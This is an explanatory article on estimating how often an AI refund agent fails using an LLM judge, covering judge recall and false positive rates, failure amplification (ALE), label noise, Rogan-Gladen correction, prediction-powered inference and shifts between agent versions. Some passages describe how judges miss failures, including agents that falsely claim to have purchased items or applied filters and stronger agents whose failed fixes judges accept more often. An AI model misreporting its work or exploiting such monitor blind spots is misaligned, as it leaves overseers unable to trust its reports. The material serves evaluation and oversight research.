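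A rerun of the step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13 natural failures, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops, so its recall was about half as high on the natural ones. The injected runs end with a message that the agent is looking into the request. In the seven natural runs that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a solution. This was the only type of fault for which Mohammadi could compare injected and natural failures. The natural sample is small, with an exact interval for recall of 19% to 75%, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

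An injected fault can also be easier to detect because of how the program made it. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunds the full price, but its reply, taken from the clean run, states the smaller authorised amount. A judge that sees every step can notice this mismatch without checking eligibility. When Qwen2.5 acted as the agent, it made 20 refunds, and each reply stated the amount actually refunded.

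The refund company can still learn a lot from injected faults during development. If an engineer removes the eligibility check from 50 runs and the judge misses half of these failures, the company learns that the judge needs revising without having to read 5,000 runs. The engineer should replay each run after removing the check, so that later steps don't mention its result. Each faulty run should go in the same training, development or test set as the original run it was made from. The company should report recall on injected faults separately, because if it combined 50 easy injected failures with 10 natural ones, the result would mostly reflect how well the judge handles the easy ones.

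### Amplifying a failure and calculating back

If a company can change the model behind the agent, it can make the model fail more often. Reichherzer and colleagues use this idea in ALE, a method for estimating failure rates too low to measure directly. ALE applies when developers have trained a model further to suppress a failure, as with the model trained to compare secret tokens safely.

1. **Amplify.** A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. ALE compares the probabilities from the original model and the trained one, then exaggerates the difference in the direction of the original. A token's new probability is proportional to *p*(original) × [*p*(original) / *p*(trained)]^*α*. Setting *α* to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Suppose a token that leads to insecure code has a probability of 1% in the original model and 0.1% in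 the trained one. At *α* = 1, it gets ten times its original weight, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.
2. **Locate.** The program generates text at several values of *α*, without labels, and measures how far the probabilities have moved from the original model's. From this it infers roughly how the failure rate is rising. It picks a value at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line.
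3. **Estimate.** The program generates a new batch at that value and labels it. The token probabilities of each failing output show how quickly that output becomes more likely as *α* increases. The average over all failing outputs gives the slope of the line, which the program follows back to the original and trained models.

For the secret tokens, ALE selected *α* = 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) were failures. The trained model is at *α* = −1, which is 5.5 lower. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the trained model's failure rate would be 0.121 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 0.003%. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7, so it depends heavily on the line staying straight.

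Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the count. On the longer tasks, the worst underestimate was about an eighth of the count, and the worst overestimate was about five times the count. This accuracy is good enough to tell a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 1%, but not to decide whether an agent is just above or just below a 2% limit.

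ALE requires every token probability from both versions of the model, which a company that uses a model through an online service usually can't get. It also works only if the training changed how often the failure occurs. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. A support agent's runs also depend on customers and tool results, which the experiments didn't cover.

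The result estimates how often the model fails but doesn't measure how many natural failures a judge catches. The company could run its judge on the amplified failures, but these may differ in kind from natural ones. For two of the 12 longer coding targets, none of the failing programs from the model of interest appeared among the amplified failures. Reichherzer and colleagues also made a second estimate by reweighting the amplified failures, which failed for the same reason. For one of the two targets, it was about 1% of the direct count.

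*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one output in ten reaches a first level of closeness to failure, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then five levels give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The method measures closeness from a model's internal representation of the text. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. SCARCE needs labelled examples to convert closeness into a failure rate. When the researchers used the old conversion on a new type of attack, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they refitted the conversion on labelled data. Like ALE, SCARCE estimates a failure rate but does not measure a judge's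 recall.

### When half the labelled failures are clean

Suppose the company's experts mislabel 1% of runs, rather than none as assumed so far. That error rate would be excellent for most labelling work. If 100 of 10,000 runs are failures, the experts correctly label 99 of them, but they also label 99 of the 9,900 clean runs as failures. Half of the 198 runs labelled as failures are therefore clean.

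A perfect judge would flag only the 99 real failures, so its measured recall would be 50%. The refund judge, with a true recall of 90%, would flag about 89 of the real failures and 2 of the clean runs mislabelled as failures, for a measured recall of 46%. Its measured false positive rate would stay at about 2%, because only one of the 9,800 runs labelled clean is really a failure.

The same errors do little harm among the 288 flagged runs, where real failures are common. The experts would label about 91 of those runs as failures, and only 2 of those labels would be wrong. The errors do more harm in the sample of 500 unflagged runs. The experts would wrongly label about 5 clean runs in it as failures, although it would contain only 0.5 real failures on average. Each mistake counts as 19 failures in the estimate, so the company would estimate that the judge had missed over 100 failures instead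 of 10. Webber also warns of this, and suggests having a more authoritative reviewer recheck some of the labels to estimate and correct the error rate.

The usual precaution is to have two people label each run without seeing each other's labels, and a third person decide when they disagree, which is called adjudication. This doubles the reading. If each person errs independently on 1% of runs, the first two would disagree on about 200 of 10,000 runs. After adjudication, only about 3 of the 103 runs labelled as failures would actually be clean.

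If a second person checked only the runs that the first labelled as failures, they would read 198 runs instead of 10,000 and remove all but about one of the 99 mistakes. In the sample of 500 unflagged runs, they would check only five or six. But this check can't find failures that the first person missed. If missed failures are common, perhaps because the evidence is buried in a long tool result, the labels have the same verification bias as the judge's score. The second person should therefore also read a random sample of the runs labelled clean.

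People's errors aren't fully independent either. Two reviewers who misread the same sentence in the refund policy will agree on the wrong label, and an adjudicator will never see the run. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict may also defer to it. Rechecking only the runs where the judge and the human label differ is a problem too, because any correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the judge's measured error rates can only fall. A fair recheck includes some runs where the two agreed.

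### Criteria that change during labelling

Some labels are wrong because nobody has yet decided what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic evaluators. The tool suggested criteria, asked users to mark outputs as good or bad, and chose the evaluators that best matched their marks. Participants needed criteria to judge the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they judged, and some went back and changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs. The study was small and used a single task, but its participants all worked with language models in real products.

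The refund company might start with a rule that every refund needs an eligibility check. A reviewer then finds a run in which the agent checked one item but refunded two from the same order, and she labels it clean. After seeing several more like it, including one in which the second item wasn't refundable, she decides that each item needs its own check. Her early labels now follow a different rule from her later ones. If such cases make up 0.5% of runs, the new rule raises the agent's measured failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, although the agent hasn't changed.

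This seems to conflict with the advice to finalize the rubric before anyone reads the test runs. The company can do both by revising the criteria while it labels the training and development runs, where it needs to read failures closely anyway. Once it stops finding new questions in new runs, it writes down the final rubric, including its decisions on difficult cases, and relabels the earlier runs. It labels the test set only after that.

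The test runs may still contain a case that the rubric doesn't cover. If the company changes the rubric to cover it, the reviewers should relabel every test run that the change could affect, whether or not the judge got it right, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the company also adds the new rule to the judge's prompt, it needs new test runs to measure the revised judge. If the company records the rubric version with each label, it can find the runs that need relabelling and later check whether a rise in the failure rate came from the agent or from a stricter definition.

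## Estimating the true failure rate from a judge's verdicts

The refund company's judge flagged 288 of the new agent's 10,000 runs. This flag rate of 2.88% includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures, so the company has to correct it to estimate how often the agent really fails. The best-known correction uses the recall and false positive rate the company measured on its test set. People often call measuring these two rates "calibration", but they also use that word for a different property of a judge.

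### Two meanings of calibration

Judge calibration means measuring a judge's recall and false positive rate against human labels. Confidence calibration applies to judges that return a probability of failure. Such a judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual failure rates. For example, 90% of the runs it gives a 90% probability of failure should be failures.

The expected calibration error and the Brier score are two common measures of confidence calibration, and lower is better for both. To calculate the expected calibration error, the company groups runs by their stated probability of failure, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of runs that failed, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean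 run.

Suppose the refund judge assigns a 98% probability of failure to every run it flags and a 9% probability to every run it passes. Both figures are right when half the runs are failures.

| | Even mix | 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among runs given 98% | 98% | 31% |
| Failures among runs given 9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Average stated probability | 50% | 12% |
| Expected calibration error | about 0 | 0.11 |
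| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.028 |

A company that checked these probabilities on a balanced set and then averaged them over its 10,000 runs would estimate a failure rate of 12% when the true rate is 1%. The Brier score would not reveal this error, because it improves as failures become rarer. Even a useless judge that gave every run a 1% probability of failure would get a good score of 0.010.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this change a prevalence shift, meaning that the classes become more or less common while the cases within each class stay the same. If the company knew the new failure rate, it could adjust each probability by converting it to odds, the chance of a failure divided by the chance of a clean run. Going from 50% failures to 1% divides the odds by 99. A run with a 90% probability of failure has odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to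 11, a probability of about 8%.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) makes this adjustment without new labels. It takes the average of the judge's probabilities as a first guess at the failure rate, recalculates every probability using that guess, takes the new average, and repeats. In the refund example, the guesses fall from 12% to 4%, then 2%, and settle at 1%. This works because the judge's probabilities were calibrated on the balanced set. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* warns that EM may not find the true rate, even with unlimited data, if the model is miscalibrated.

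Companies can also recalibrate a judge by fitting a rule that converts its scores into better probabilities. They should fit this rule on development runs, for the same reason they choose the threshold there. In the 2026 paper, the researchers fitted five recalibration methods on a development set with the original mix of classes, then tested them on data resampled to other mixes.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

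A company that uses only the judge's verdicts doesn't need its probabilities. With *p*, *r* and *f* again standing for the failure rate, recall and false positive rate, the flag rate *g* is the sum of caught failures and false alarms:

*g* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*.

Solving for the failure rate gives

*p* = (*g* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

which is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, divided by Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. For the refund judge, it gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or exactly 1%. The subtraction removes the flags that the judge would raise if every run were clean. The division is necessary because each percentage point of failures adds only 0.88 points to the flag rate.

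The calculation is exact only if both error rates are exact. With a recall of 90%, the estimate depends on how many false alarms the judge happens to raise on the 100 clean runs in its test set.

| False alarms in 100 clean runs | Chance, if the true rate is 2% | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.0% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 0% |

With three or more false alarms, the formula gives a negative number, which the company would round up to zero. Two false alarms happen to give the right answer here, but they are compatible with any false positive rate from 0.2% to 7%. Over that range, the estimated failure rate falls from 2.9% to 0.

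An error in recall affects the estimate far less than an equal error in the false positive rate. If the company's figure for the false positive rate is one percentage point too high, the estimated failure rate is about 1.1 points too low, but the same error in recall changes the estimate by only 0.01 points. The ratio between the two effects is (1 − *p*) / *p*, or 99 at a failure rate of 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* derives the same ratio for a more elaborate method and concludes that an accurate false positive rate is especially important for models that rarely fail.

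### How uncertain the estimate is

Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. If *n* is the number of runs that only the judge has labelled, *c* the number of clean runs in the test set and *d* the number of failures in it, the variance is

[*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*c* + *p*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*d*] / J².

The first term comes from the flag rate, which would be slightly different on another 10,000 runs. The second comes from the false positive rate and the third from recall. With 100 clean runs and 50 failures in the test set, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the second term makes up more than 98% of the sum. Labelling more clean runs would therefore help a lot, while judging ten times as many runs would hardly help.

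To calculate an interval, Lee and colleagues first add one right and one wrong verdict to each set of labelled runs, which makes the method more reliable when counts are small. The table shows the 95% interval their method gives for the refund agent, assuming the judge flags 2% of clean runs and catches 45 of 50 failures.

| Clean runs in the test set | Standard error | 95% interval for the failure rate |
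|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 points | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0% to 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 points | 0.3% to 1.7% |

Lee and colleagues also provide a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between failures and clean runs. For the refund judge, the rule gives about one failure for every 15 clean runs, whereas practitioners recommend an even split for building a judge. With only 150 labels, a company following the rule would have about ten failures, too few to estimate recall itself precisely.

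The flag rate also limits the false positive rate. If a judge flags failures more often than clean runs, its false positive rate can't exceed its flag rate, so a judge that flags about 2.88% of all runs can't have a false positive rate of 7%. However, this limit doesn't rule out low false positive rates, which imply a high failure rate. Even without any clean labels, the company would know that the failure rate is at most about 2.88% / 0.9, or 3.2%. The 100 clean runs lower that maximum only to 2.9%.

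The formula divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the flag rate or false positive rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of only 0.09 when Mistral Large judged another model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 makes those errors about 11 times larger. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, but for rare failures a high J isn't enough. Dividing by the refund judge's J of 0.88 magnifies errors by only 14%, but with 100 clean runs the estimate is still too uncertain to be of much use.

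A correction can make an estimate worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 paper by Greiner which found that correction can increase the average squared error. The refund judge's raw flag rate is 1.9 percentage points too high, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. With fewer than about 70 clean runs, the standard error would exceed the error that the correction removes.

Lee and colleagues found something similar when they ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They used 10% of the human votes to measure each judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the share of correct rankings from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the votes, the corrected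 rankings were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw ones.

The intervals were more dependable. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals included the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, and the true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, far from the rates that matter for rare failures.

### Labelling random runs instead

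The company could ignore the judge, have people label a random sample of the new agent's runs, and report the share that failed. In a sample of 1,000 runs, it would find about 10 failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The standard error reflects only random sampling, because this comparison assumes that the human labels are right.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the same labels are more useful for correcting a judge. They assume that people label a large random sample and that the judge can label an unlimited number of runs. In failure terms, the judge helps only if

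*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ [*p* × *r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *f*)] / J².

The left side is the variance per label from human labels alone, and the right side is the variance per label with the corrected judge. For the refund judge, these are 0.0099 and 0.0262, so using the judge makes the variance about 2.6 times larger. With the judge, it would take 2,600 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels from a random sample without it. The judge would begin to help at a failure rate of about 2.9%.

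If a judge is equally accurate on failures and clean runs, the condition depends only on that accuracy and the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Accuracy at which the judge starts to help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

For rare failures, the required accuracy is almost the same as that of a judge that never flags anything.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to help because they often disagreed with people about which answer was better. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The refund judge is much more accurate than the Chatbot Arena judges, but it still isn't accurate enough to help because the failures are so rare.

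The comparison favours human labels partly because it covers only one agent. Without a judge, the company has to label a new random sample of runs for each version, but it can reuse a judge's test set as long as the error rates still apply. With 3,000 clean runs in the test set, the judge's estimate has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. Matching that without a judge would take about 820 random labels per version, so using the judge would take fewer labels in total from the fourth version onwards. However, any mistake in the measured error rates would affect every estimate. If the measured false positive rate were too low, for example, every version would seem to fail more often than it really does.

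### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses human labels to correct the judge's average error without calculating recall or the false positive rate. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the agent's runs and the judge labels both the sample and the remaining runs. The estimate is

flag rate on the other runs − (flag rate in the sample − failure rate in the sample).

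Suppose people find 10 failures in a sample of 1,000 runs, and the judge flags 29 of those runs. The judge overstates the sample's failure rate by 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from a flag rate of 2.88% on 10,000 other runs gives an estimate of 0.98%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, but chance variation in the sample can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the judge happened to flag 35 of the 1,000 runs and people still found 10 failures, the estimate would fall to 0.38%.

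*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, includes an example of this loss of precision. When a simple linear model made the predictions, a study of deforestation needed 40 human labels to reach a conclusion that took only 35 without predictions.

The successor to PPI, PPI++, reduces the influence of the judge:

failure rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate on the other runs − flag rate in the sample).

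A weight *λ* of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. With *m* labelled runs and *n* others, the best weight is

*λ* = [share of failures among flagged runs − share of failures among passed runs] × *n* / (*n* + *m*).

For the refund judge, the weight is (0.3125 − 0.001) × 10/11, or about 0.28. It is low because most of the judge's flags are wrong. In the unlucky sample with 35 flags, PPI++ would give 0.83%, much closer to the truth than PPI's 0.38%.

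*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method's estimate for large random samples. Its formulas give these standard errors for 1,000 randomly chosen, labelled runs and 10,000 other runs.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.55 points |
| PPI | 0.48 points |
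| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.27 points |

PPI++ is the only one of the three corrections that improves on the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that when there are only two possible verdicts, no standard method does better than PPI++ with the best weight.

The paper also tests the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and included the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost useless at 76 to 96 points wide. But both judges in this test were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the lowest rate in the paper's simulations was 10%. For the refund judge, the widths of the two methods' intervals differ by a factor of only two.

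### How many labels the judge can save

The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels limits how much PPI++ can help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which uses this figure to plan sample sizes, explains it as the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. For a judge with two verdicts, it equals

J² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*g*(1 − *g*)].

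The refund judge's verdicts explain 78% of the variation in whether runs fail when half of them do, but only 27% at a 1% failure rate and 4% at 0.1%. At a 1% failure rate, using the judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by at most 27%.

A stricter threshold would save more. With the earlier strict threshold (70% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate), the verdicts account for 54% of the variation. With the lenient one (95% recall and a 5% false positive rate), they account for only 14%, even though its J is the highest. The strict threshold would therefore be a good choice for estimating how common bad refunds are, although it misses too many of them to be a good choice for catching them.

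These figures assume that the company knows the best weight, but it has to estimate the weight from its labelled runs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the estimator can be worse than human labels alone when there are too few labels, although *PPI++* (2023), the method's original paper, describes it as never worse. They calculated the exact variance of cross-fitting, a version that estimates the weight on one half of the labelled runs and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

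For normally distributed data, the judge's correlation with the truth has to be greater than 1/√(*m*/2 − 2), where *m* is the number of labels. The refund judge's correlation of 0.52 would meet this condition with 12 labels, but whether a run contains a failure is a yes-or-no outcome, which isn't normally distributed, and at a 1% failure rate a sample of 12 probably contains no failures. For the refund judge, the paper's exact formula gives a minimum of about 280 labels, which would include about three failures on average. With 1,000 labels, PPI++ would reduce the variance by about 20% rather than the theoretical 27%.

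Simpler versions of PPI++ use the same labels to choose the weight and to make the estimate, and their intervals can be too narrow. Mani and colleagues prove that the usual formula always makes these intervals narrower than those from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test with 20 labels on protein data, these intervals included the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or from human labels alone.

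### Enriched test sets and random samples

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction and Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++, but they make different assumptions about the labelled data. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the runs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues allow the labelled set to contain a different share of failures than the runs being evaluated, as long as the judge has the same recall and false positive rate on both.

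The difference is large for the refund company, whose test set has 50 failures and 100 clean runs. The judge flags 47 of these 150 runs, 3 fewer than the number of failures, so it understates the failure rate there by 2 points. PPI would add those 2 points to the flag rate of 2.88% and report 4.9%. If the company calculated the weight from the same 150 runs, PPI++ would report about 8%, because it would treat a flag as 96% likely to be right. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%, since recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of failures in the test set.

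Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true accuracy at 50% in the evaluated data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. PPI was right on average only when the two matched, while the Rogan-Gladen correction was right throughout. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work, so their proof of greater precision doesn't contradict Lee's result.

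A company with an enriched test set should therefore use the Rogan-Gladen correction and report its wide interval. PPI++ is the better choice if the company can label a random sample of the new agent's runs. Fiedler notes that PPI++ needs labels from the agent under evaluation, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from other agents if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

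A company can also enrich a sample and keep the advantages of random labels. Chen and colleagues outline an extension in which the chance of labelling a run may depend on the judge's verdict, as long as the company knows that chance and weights the labels accordingly. The refund company could do this with the sample described earlier, which includes all 288 flagged runs, 90 of them failures, and a random 500 of the passed runs. Each failure among those 500 would count as about 19.

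| Failures among the 500 passed runs | Chance | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 32% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.3% |

This sample was too small to measure recall, but it works much better for estimating the failure rate, because most of the failures are among the flagged runs and the company has counted those directly. The standard error is 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for 788 labels on random runs. The estimate also doesn't use any error rates from older runs. At a 1% failure rate, the judge is more useful for choosing which runs people should read than for producing verdicts to correct afterwards.

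### Maximum likelihood with limits on the error rates

Maximum likelihood estimation combines all the data in one calculation. It finds the failure rate, recall and false positive rate that together make the observed counts most probable. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 runs the judge catches 9 failures, misses 1, raises 20 false alarms and correctly passes 970 runs. It also flags 288 of 10,000 other runs. The logarithm of the probability of these results, apart from a constant, is

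9 log(*pr*) + 1 log(*p*(1 − *r*)) + 20 log((1 − *p*)*f*) + 970 log((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) + 288 log(*g*) + 9,712 log(1 − *g*),

where *g* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). A program tries different values of *p*, *r* and *f* until it finds the maximum. Chen and colleagues prove that on large random samples this method is as precise as PPI++ with the best weight. For an enriched test set, the company would leave the factors *p* and 1 − *p* out of the first four terms, because it chose the number of failures itself. The last two terms automatically prevent the false positive rate from going far above the flag rate.

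With few labels, the calculation can produce implausible error rates. To prevent this, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts recall and the false positive rate to ranges based on the labelled runs. Each range is a 75% credible interval, so if every rate was equally likely before seeing the labels, the true rate has a 75% probability of being inside it. In the example, recall must be between about 71% and 94%, and the false positive rate between about 1.6% and 2.6%. The best fit is already inside both ranges, so the limits don't change the result. They matter when the labelled sample and the larger set of verdicts imply different error rates.

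The limits make the estimate more stable but can bias it, because a 75% interval misses the true rate fairly often. The researchers tested this trade-off by estimating a classifier's error rate on toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that first grouped the cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

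A 9% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller. Going from 100 to 1,000 clean runs would cut the refund company's standard error by two thirds. The method's theory also covers only limits fixed at single values, but the company would calculate ranges from the same labels it uses for the estimate.

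## When a judge's error rates stop applying

The Rogan-Gladen correction saves labels only if the refund company can measure its judge once and reuse the results for later versions of the agent. This assumes that, given whether a run contains a bad refund, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which agent produced the run. The failure rate may change between versions, but the judge must still catch 90% of the failures and flag 2% of the clean runs.

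A judge's error rates can change from one agent version to the next, even though nobody tells the judge which version it is reading, because different versions produce different runs. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of short clean runs and 5% of long ones. If a quarter of the old agent's clean runs are long, the judge's false positive rate on that agent is 2%. If half of the new agent's clean runs are long, the rate rises to 3%, even though the judge treats each kind of run as before.

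### How one percentage point doubles the estimate

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that results from reusing old rates. They count successes as positive, so the version here is converted to failures. Let *r*₀ and *f*₀ be the recall and false positive rate on the labelled runs, and *r*₁ and *f*₁ the true rates on the new agent's runs. With plenty of data, the corrected estimate differs from the true failure rate *p* by

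[*p* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (1 − *p*) × (*f*₁ − *f*₀)] / (*r*₀ − *f*₀).

If the false positive rate rises from 2% to 3% and recall stays at 90%, the error in the estimated failure rate is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.88, or 1.1 percentage points. The company would estimate a failure rate of 2.1% when the true rate is still 1%, and would block an agent that meets its 2% limit. Labelling more of the old runs would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

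A fall in the false positive rate is more dangerous. If it dropped from 2% to 1%, an agent that failed in 3% of runs would appear to fail in 1.9%, and the company would release it.

Ameur and colleagues used a partly simulated benchmark with four agents to measure the error from reusing a judge's error rates across agents. They corrected the agents' success rates with the judge's exact average error rates on the labelled runs, so the remaining error came almost entirely from applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias in an agent's success rate was 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and in 250 repetitions the corrected estimates never ranked all four agents correctly. When people also labelled a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95%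 of the time. The size of these errors depends on how the simulation was set up, and the researchers say the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

### A new version with longer runs

Ameur and colleagues illustrate how much run length might matter with real data from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), for which experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. The table shows the share of successful runs that each judge recognised as successes.

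| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Long or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

The judges labeled the other successes as failures, so their false positive rates rose from 12–16% on short runs to 52–82% on long ones. Using a judge's error rates on three of the agents to correct the fourth agent's success rate gave estimates that ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high.

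These figures need some caution because Ameur and colleagues took them from an earlier analysis that they don't identify and didn't rerun. Lù and colleagues compare judges by benchmark, and their closest figures concern task complexity. Their GPT-4o judge recognised 94.6% of successes on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but only 55.8% on the more complex WorkArena++. The published rates imply 35 of 37 successes and 29 of 52, so the gap is too large to be chance. The judge caught about 93% of the failures on both. However, complex tasks differ from basic ones in more than length, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet run their planned experiment to isolate the effect of length.

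In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested the assumption on successive versions of real agents. In the main data set, 35 configurations of a coding agent each tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Automated tests determined whether each fix worked, and three judges assessed the fixes without seeing the test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, caught 60% of the failed fixes for a typical agent, but its rate ranged from 31% to 98% across agents.

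The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix when it came from a better agent. On the same bugs, their recall for failures was 21 to 26 points lower for the more capable half of the agents than for the less capable half. They were also less likely to reject a better agent's successful fixes. Both differences raise a stronger agent's score, so a company that improves its agent could overestimate the improvement. Across 20 pairs of successive agent versions, the judges' raw scores overstated the improvement by an average of 2.8 points.

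Li then corrected each new version's score with the previous version's error rates, which raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of the increase came from noise in the measured rates, and part from the judges' weakness. Their Youden's J was typically about 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction multiplied any change in the error rates by about 2.5 to 5, compared with 1.14 for the refund judge. On the web-agent data, where the judges were better, reusing one agent's rates for another raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7.

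A new version may also have habits that the judge penalises. In a test with two customer-service agents, one of Li's judges preferred the agent that scored nine points lower on the benchmark. The judge had marked down the better agent for a procedural habit that the benchmark doesn't score. Whether such a habit matters depends on the company's rubric, but it can change the judge's false positive rate even if the agent fails just as often.

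### New kinds of failure

Recall is an average over different kinds of failure, so it changes when their proportions change. Suppose the refund judge catches 95% of failures where the agent skips the eligibility check, but only 45% of those where the agent runs the check and ignores the answer. If nine in ten failures are skipped checks, the judge's recall is 90%. If engineers then fix most of the skipped checks, so that nine in ten of the remaining failures are ignored answers, recall falls to 50%. If the new agent fails in 3% of runs, the old error rates give an estimate of 1.6%, which is below the company's limit.

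A judge's detection rates can differ by more than this between kinds of failure. The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's test caught every skipped eligibility check but only 18% of invented promises. Lù and colleagues describe other failures that judges tend to miss. In one run, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge reported a purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim.

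It is hard to predict whether a judge's error rate will rise or fall. In the web-agent data, judges were more likely to accept a failed run if other agents had completed the same task. Li registered a prediction that the coding data would show the same pattern, but found the opposite.

### An updated judge

If the company changes its judge model, it can't keep the old error rates, because the new model may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, as GPT-5-mini and Qwen were in the phone tests by Wang and colleagues. The company also can't mix verdicts from two models. When Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through Li's study, Li left it out of the main analysis instead of using another model for the missing verdicts.

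Replacing the judge is the easiest change to deal with, because the company already has human labels. As Fiedler points out, it can measure the new judge's recall and false positive rate on the existing labelled runs without further labelling, unless it also uses the results to choose between several models.

The company can also rerun its judge on a fixed set of labelled runs every week to catch a provider's unannounced updates. But this check can't detect a problem with a new agent, as Li formally proves. The runs in the fixed set came from older agents, so the judge's score on them stays the same however different the new agent's runs are.

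### An agent tuned against the judge

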